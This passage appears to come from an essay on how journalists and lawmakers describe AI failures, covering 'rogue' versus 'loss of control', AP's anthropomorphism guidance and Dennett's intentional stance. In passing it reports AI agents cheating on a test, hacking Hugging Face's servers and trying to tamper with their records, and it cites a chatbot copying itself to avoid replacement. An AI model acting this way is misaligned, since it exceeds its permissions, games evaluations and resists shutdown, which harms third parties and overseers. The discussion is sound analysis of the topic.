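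None of these legal routes depends on whether the agents were "rogue". A judge would ask what OpenAI knew, what precautions it took and what damage followed. The word could matter more to a jury, because jurors might blame the machine and then have to decide who should pay for its share of the damage.

### From speeches to statutes

Blumenthal's press release uses both vocabularies. In the headline, agents "went rogue". Further down, the release calls the attack an example of "loss-of-control scenarios" while promoting the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Blumenthal and Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying a system, and would have the department study the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents".

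According to Roll Call, those incidents include loss of control, foreign adversaries using a system as a weapon, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Even an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could cause the last of these. The bill was still a proposal when Blumenthal asked colleagues to support it at the September hearing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

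New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version treated a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident. This wording plainly describes what newspapers call going rogue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

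The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The legal term "loss of control" is more useful in a statute than "rogue," which draws attention to the machine's character. "Loss of control" points to the people who were supposed to be in charge, so an investigator can ask who lost control, when, and whether they could have regained it.

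The laws still use some human-like language. California's act also covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer, and the European code lists deception and "power-seeking" among the possible sources of lost control. An inspector can check for such behavior by finding out whether a model falsified a log or collected passwords it did not need. It would be much harder to establish that a model had gone rogue. A strict critic of anthropomorphism would still object to both "deceptive" and "power-seeking".

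The reporting threshold matters more than which of these terms a law uses. California's law counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face attack did not qualify on that ground. A lawyer might argue that the agents used deceptive techniques, because they tried to tamper with their records, but the law also requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lower threshold could have obliged OpenAI to report the attack, but replacing "loss of control" with "rogue behaviour" would not have.

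The weakness of "incident" is that it sounds mild. It can cover a stray email or an attack on a hospital. Statutes can use such a bland term because they define it, but a headline has no room for a definition, which may be one reason journalists and politicians prefer stronger words.

Officials elsewhere also tend to write about control. At a 2023 summit in Britain, the British, Chinese and American governments and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China's 2025 framework for AI safety lists preventing loss of control among its principles. Both are carefully drafted formal documents, so they are weak evidence of how ministers in London, Brussels or Beijing talk in speeches or interviews.

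The metaphor also changes slightly in translation. In 葉's report, the title of Hawley's hearing became 流氓AI, which a Chinese reader could take to mean "hooligan AI". The word "hooligan" suggests someone who makes trouble, but not someone who has broken away from a master.

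## Should reporters stop describing AI in human terms?

A week before Hawley's hearing on "Rogue AI", the Associated Press (AP) told journalists to avoid giving AI human characteristics. "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand," it wrote on X on 23 September 2026. Many American newsrooms follow the AP Stylebook, so the advice could change a lot of headlines. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects indignant replies from employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

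### What AP tells journalists

Journalists had heard similar advice before. On 9 February 2023, two days after Microsoft launched the chatbot later known as Sydney, the journalism institute Poynter (2023) told them not to anthropomorphise AI tools. Reporters still wrote stories about a lovesick chatbot that month.

In August 2026, a Bluesky user asked AP to ban "hallucinate" as "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term". According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), AP seemed open to the discussion but unlikely to change its position yet. A strict reading of the September advice would rule out the word anyway, because hallucinating is something people do.

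AP's advice apparently allows reporters to write that an AI agent acted, but not that it wanted anything. The May 2026 edition of the Stylebook added an entry on "AI agent". *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) summarises the definition as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. The entry also advises writers to explain what the agent is for.

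AP also has newsroom standards for how its journalists use AI. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that a July 2026 revision allowed them to use it for tasks such as early research, translation and headlines if a journalist reviews the results. *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (White, 2026) lists another update in October.

In its original standards on generative AI, the Associated Press told staff to treat anything these tools produce as "unvetted source material". The same rule would also improve reporting on AI failures. Reporters who applied it to Grok's "heartfelt apology" would have checked whether xAI had written it. A ban on human terms would have prevented the headline in which Grok apologised, but not *The Guardian*'s equally wrong claim that xAI had promised repairs.

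### Who built it, and who was using it?

The most common argument for plain wording is that human terms hide the people responsible. Axios' *AI's colossal puppet show* (2023) made an early version of this argument, saying that the more independence people attribute to software, the more easily its designers can avoid responsibility for its errors.

Media critic Parker Molloy, who objected to NBC's headline about Grok, gives a less obvious example in The Present Age. When a headline says ChatGPT "refuses" to do something, OpenAI doesn't have to explain what it has chosen to block. Molloy would have replaced NBC's headline with "Musk's AI Company Apologizes After Chatbot Posts Hitler Praise", which is accurate and not much longer.

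Naming the company doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. For *The Wall Street Journal*'s story about Jacob Irwin's delusions, Molloy suggests the headline "OpenAI Knew Its AI Was Dangerous, Kept It Running Anyway". OpenAI had found in April 2025 that its model was too flattering and had begun to withdraw the changes responsible. Irwin's harmful conversations took place in May, which suggests the repair was inadequate, but the headline implies there was no repair. The headline also describes the company in human terms by saying it "knew" something.

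Anika Collier Navaroli, who answers journalists' questions about technology, makes the accountability argument in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. She thinks reporters make things worse by repeating the human terms that companies use. In the Hugging Face case, reporters added "rogue" themselves, but the word could hide OpenAI's part in the attack no matter who chose it.

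Navaroli mocks the word with a story about a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by entering a surname and room number. She asks whether this agent had escaped containment, and answers that it was a child with "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation". The joke works because the child did nothing alarming, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Her explanation also relies on the child's motivation, which is close to the "want" that AP says AI systems lack.

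In policy documents, human terms can also hide the organisation that uses a system. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that such terms can shift attention away from deployers as well as developers. Someone who reads that "an AI denied her claim" does not learn which insurer used the software or who sold it.

In experiments, describing AI with everyday human verbs hardly changed whom readers blamed. The accountability argument is therefore a stronger reason to set rules about what a report should include than about which verbs it should use. For example, if a report on an insurer's software doesn't name the insurer, readers can't hold the company to account, whether or not they think the software has a mind.

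### Do human terms oversell AI?

The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie object to describing AI in human terms partly because such terms overstate what programs can do. Calling a program a "tutor", for example, describes what its developer might wish to build. A good tutor notices when a pupil is confused, and buyers may assume that the program does too. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) suggests replacements for many common phrases.

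| Common wording | Bender and Inie's replacement | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | Makes clear who was in charge |
| Speech recognition | Automatic transcription | Describes the result |
| Goal | Success condition | More exact, if somebody has set one |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output | No longer tells readers that the output was false |
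| Chatbot | Conversation simulator | Stresses the imitation, but is unfamiliar |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | Needs an explanation of its own |

Bender and Inie admit that some replacements are clunky, but think a longer phrase may usefully make people stop and consider what the technology does. A headline writer with room for eight words could use "the students used ChatGPT", but replacing "AI agent" would take up half the headline.

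They also want to avoid the term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026) complains in *Artificial Intelligence* that it covers unrelated technologies, from chess programs to systems that predict protein shapes, and so suggests that a single technology can do everything. The complaint applies less to current general-purpose models, which can translate, write software and prove theorems. It is still a good reason for news reports to name the system involved, since readers can't learn anything about a chatbot from a fault in a face-matching program.

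Plain terms can also make a system sound less capable than it is. Navaroli calls chatbots "autocomplete machines". Someone who took that literally would expect them to produce strange sentences, but not to attack another company for three days. Underestimating an AI agent can be as dangerous as overestimating it, particularly when someone is deciding which passwords to give it.

Much of the overselling of AI happens in product design, before a reporter writes anything. In *AI Can't Anthropomorphize Its Way to Empathy*, Navaroli asked readers whether they would trust ChatGPT as much if, instead of flirting, it blinked at them like Chuck E., a restaurant chain's mouse mascot. She finds such tools useful and recommends them for limited purposes, but she objects to a design that invites people to trust a product because it sounds friendly. Reporters can't change that design by choosing different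 words.

### Do they point regulators the wrong way?

Critics also fear that human terms lead to bad rules. Higgins argues that people have come to see AI as a being with hopes, desires and a talent for deceit, and so misunderstand its risks and how to address them. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a column for the newspaper trade, Davis argues that such language can exaggerate the threat. Molloy adds that talk of conscious machines distracts from harms such as bias and loss of privacy. But experiments found little sign of this among readers, and even Hawley's "Rogue AI" hearing spent much of its time on company liability.

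People can reject the word "rogue" without thinking the danger is small. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism and also covers researchers' calls for a slowdown. Archer's essay with Nobel Suhendra, *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), is subtitled "But they still pose risks."

Even critics of human terms for AI find them hard to avoid. Techdirt criticizes such language but then describes agents "evading containment". *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back*, from the think tank CEPA, insists that AI does not escape or go rogue and is "an engineering problem", then says that self-driving cars "make mistakes". Bender and Inie would change "mistakes" to "errors". The headline of Ahmed's column asks whether to stop talking about "faulty" models as if they were people. "Faulty" doesn't imply a person, but it has the same weakness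 as "glitch".

Some human verbs are also worth keeping because they describe what happened to a person. In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, the privacy group EPIC lists headlines it considers misleading. One is "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself", which gives a program a motive and deserves the criticism. Another begins "ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family". Here, "encouraged" describes what the messages urged him to do. Writing only that ChatGPT "output text" would weaken the accusation against OpenAI, which is the opposite of what EPIC wants.

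### Replies from inside the AI companies

Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system could have feelings, which is a good reason both for reporters not to write that a chatbot is sad and for AP not to declare that it can't be. AP could have told journalists to avoid attributing human characteristics to AI systems without saying what those systems lack.

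Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, the robot hero of *Transformers*, as mourning and loving. People "routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment", he wrote. A driver who complains that the car doesn't want to start doesn't think the car has desires. But the film review is a poor comparison, because readers know that Optimus Prime is fictional, whereas Blake Lemoine sincerely believed that LaMDA was sentient.

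Joanna Bryson, the computer scientist who wrote about Tay in 2016, takes a middle position. She told the journalist James Ball that human metaphors are normal for a car or a ship, but that people have to suppress them when something "gets too close to actually being human". In her own work, she writes that developers train models and that models generate output, and she avoids saying that models "learn" or "say" things. After decades of practice, she still has to search her drafts for every "AI" to check how she has used it. Reporters on a deadline are unlikely to manage this, but they could easily check just for accusatory words such as "lied" or "rebelled".

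Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disagreed with AP most directly. He wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that any definition of thinking must be flawed if it excludes systems that can solve the most famous open problems in mathematics. His argument is persuasive for "think", because a system that solves such a problem has to try approaches and abandon those that fail, and English has no better everyday verb for that. It gives less support for "feel" and "want", since a system might prove a theorem without feeling anything.

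All three men work for companies that benefit when AI seems impressive. Landymore's readers might reasonably keep that in mind, though it doesn't make the men's arguments any better or worse.

### When is it fair to say that a machine wants something?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to use words like "want" about a machine without first deciding whether it has feelings. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The first, the physical stance, uses the laws of nature, for example to predict that a dropped clock will fall. The second, the design stance, relies on what the thing is built to do, so someone can expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring then without knowing anything about its insides.

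In the intentional stance, a person treats the thing as a rational agent. The method has three steps:

1. Work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to observe.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its purpose.
3. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Dennett thought that talk of beliefs and desires was justified when it reliably predicted behaviour. The usual example is a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits or code, but a good player can assume that it wants to win and sees that its queen is in danger, and predict that it will probably move the queen. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm adds nothing to knowing that it switches on the heating below 20 degrees.

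OpenAI's agents are a harder case than a chess computer, and a better test of whether reporters need words like "believed" and "wanted." The agents could already have passed their test by cheating, so their attack on Hugging Face looks pointless unless a reporter adds that they wrongly believed a grader would check for cheating and wanted to know how it worked. The design stance also helps, because training that rewarded cheating makes more cheating likely, but it gives little reason to expect that the agents would look for clues about a grader.

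This explanation came after the event, when it is easy to find beliefs that fit. To check it fairly, researchers would need to make a prediction first. They could run similar agents in a sealed copy of the test and convincingly tell half of them that nobody would check their records. If those agents mostly stopped looking for the grader, describing them in terms of what they "believed" would have helped predict their behavior. If they carried on as before, reporters should stop using the word.

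Words for human emotions do worse by this standard. A person who panicked might be calmer after a rest, but when Replit's agent produced text saying that it had "panicked", its owners had no reason to expect the same of it. Dennett's test therefore supports "the agents were trying to pass a test" but not "the agents were desperate". AP's list treats "want" and "feel" alike, although a reporter may have good evidence for "want" and none for "feel".

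The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton went further in a July 2025 lecture quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). He described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after researchers told it they would replace it, and said "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". He contrasted this with the view that the behaviour is only statistical correlation. On Dennett's account, both descriptions could be true, just as a chess computer is both running code and trying to win.

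Dennett's account also shows how to test Hinton's claim. A system that doesn't want to be shut down should resist in many situations, including ones where staying on doesn't help it finish a task. If it resists only when it has been given a task, then "wants to finish the task" predicts its behaviour better and sounds much less like a fear of death.

Many philosophers think Dennett's account attributes beliefs to too many things. John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knew no Chinese could follow rules for matching Chinese symbols and give sensible answers without understanding a word. If Searle is right, accurately predicting what a machine will do doesn't prove that it understands anything. Reporters don't have to settle this, because "The agents were trying to pass a test" can help readers anticipate what such agents might do next even if the agents understand nothing.

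### One break-in in three sentences

The attack on Hugging Face shows what reporters gain and lose with each kind of wording.

| Type of wording | Sentence | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | OpenAI's agents knew they were breaking the rules but hacked Hugging Face anyway. | Readers learn that there were rules | "Knew" suggests defiance, and OpenAI appears only as the owner |
| Mechanical | Software running language models generated commands that gave it access to Hugging Face's servers. | The logs can confirm every word | The rules, the purpose and OpenAI all disappear |
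| Company as actor | OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills without its monitoring system, and Hugging Face was hacked. | Readers learn of a decision that somebody made | The hack could seem to be part of the plan |

It is hard to justify writing that the whole group of agents "knew." A reporter could instead quote the agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and let readers judge its words.

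The mechanical sentence obscures OpenAI's role even more than the human-like one does. Reporters who remove human terms still have to name the people responsible, as Bender and Inie recommend. But their advice to assign agency to people is awkward here, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would make the company's involvement clear but falsely imply that it ordered the attack.

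Reporters can state in one sentence who owned the agents, what they did and what OpenAI had failed to do: "OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face against the instructions of a test, which the company was running without its monitoring system." A headline could be "OpenAI left AI agents unmonitored before they hacked Hugging Face". AP seems to permit verbs of action such as "hacked", and neither version describes the agents' thoughts or feelings.

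Reporters can check whether an agent acted "against instructions" by comparing its instructions with the record of what it did. Although the phrase sounds like disobedience, using it doesn't require knowing anything about a machine's mind. It fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be wrong for the case of the government databases if Higgins is right that OpenAI hadn't told its agents to stay out of them. "In a way OpenAI did not expect" would be fairer there.

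Companies may like the phrase "against instructions" because it suggests that they gave the right orders. But developers know that models don't always follow written instructions, so relying on an instruction is itself a decision. A reporter who uses the phrase should therefore also ask what else would have stopped the agent, which in Replit's case was very little.
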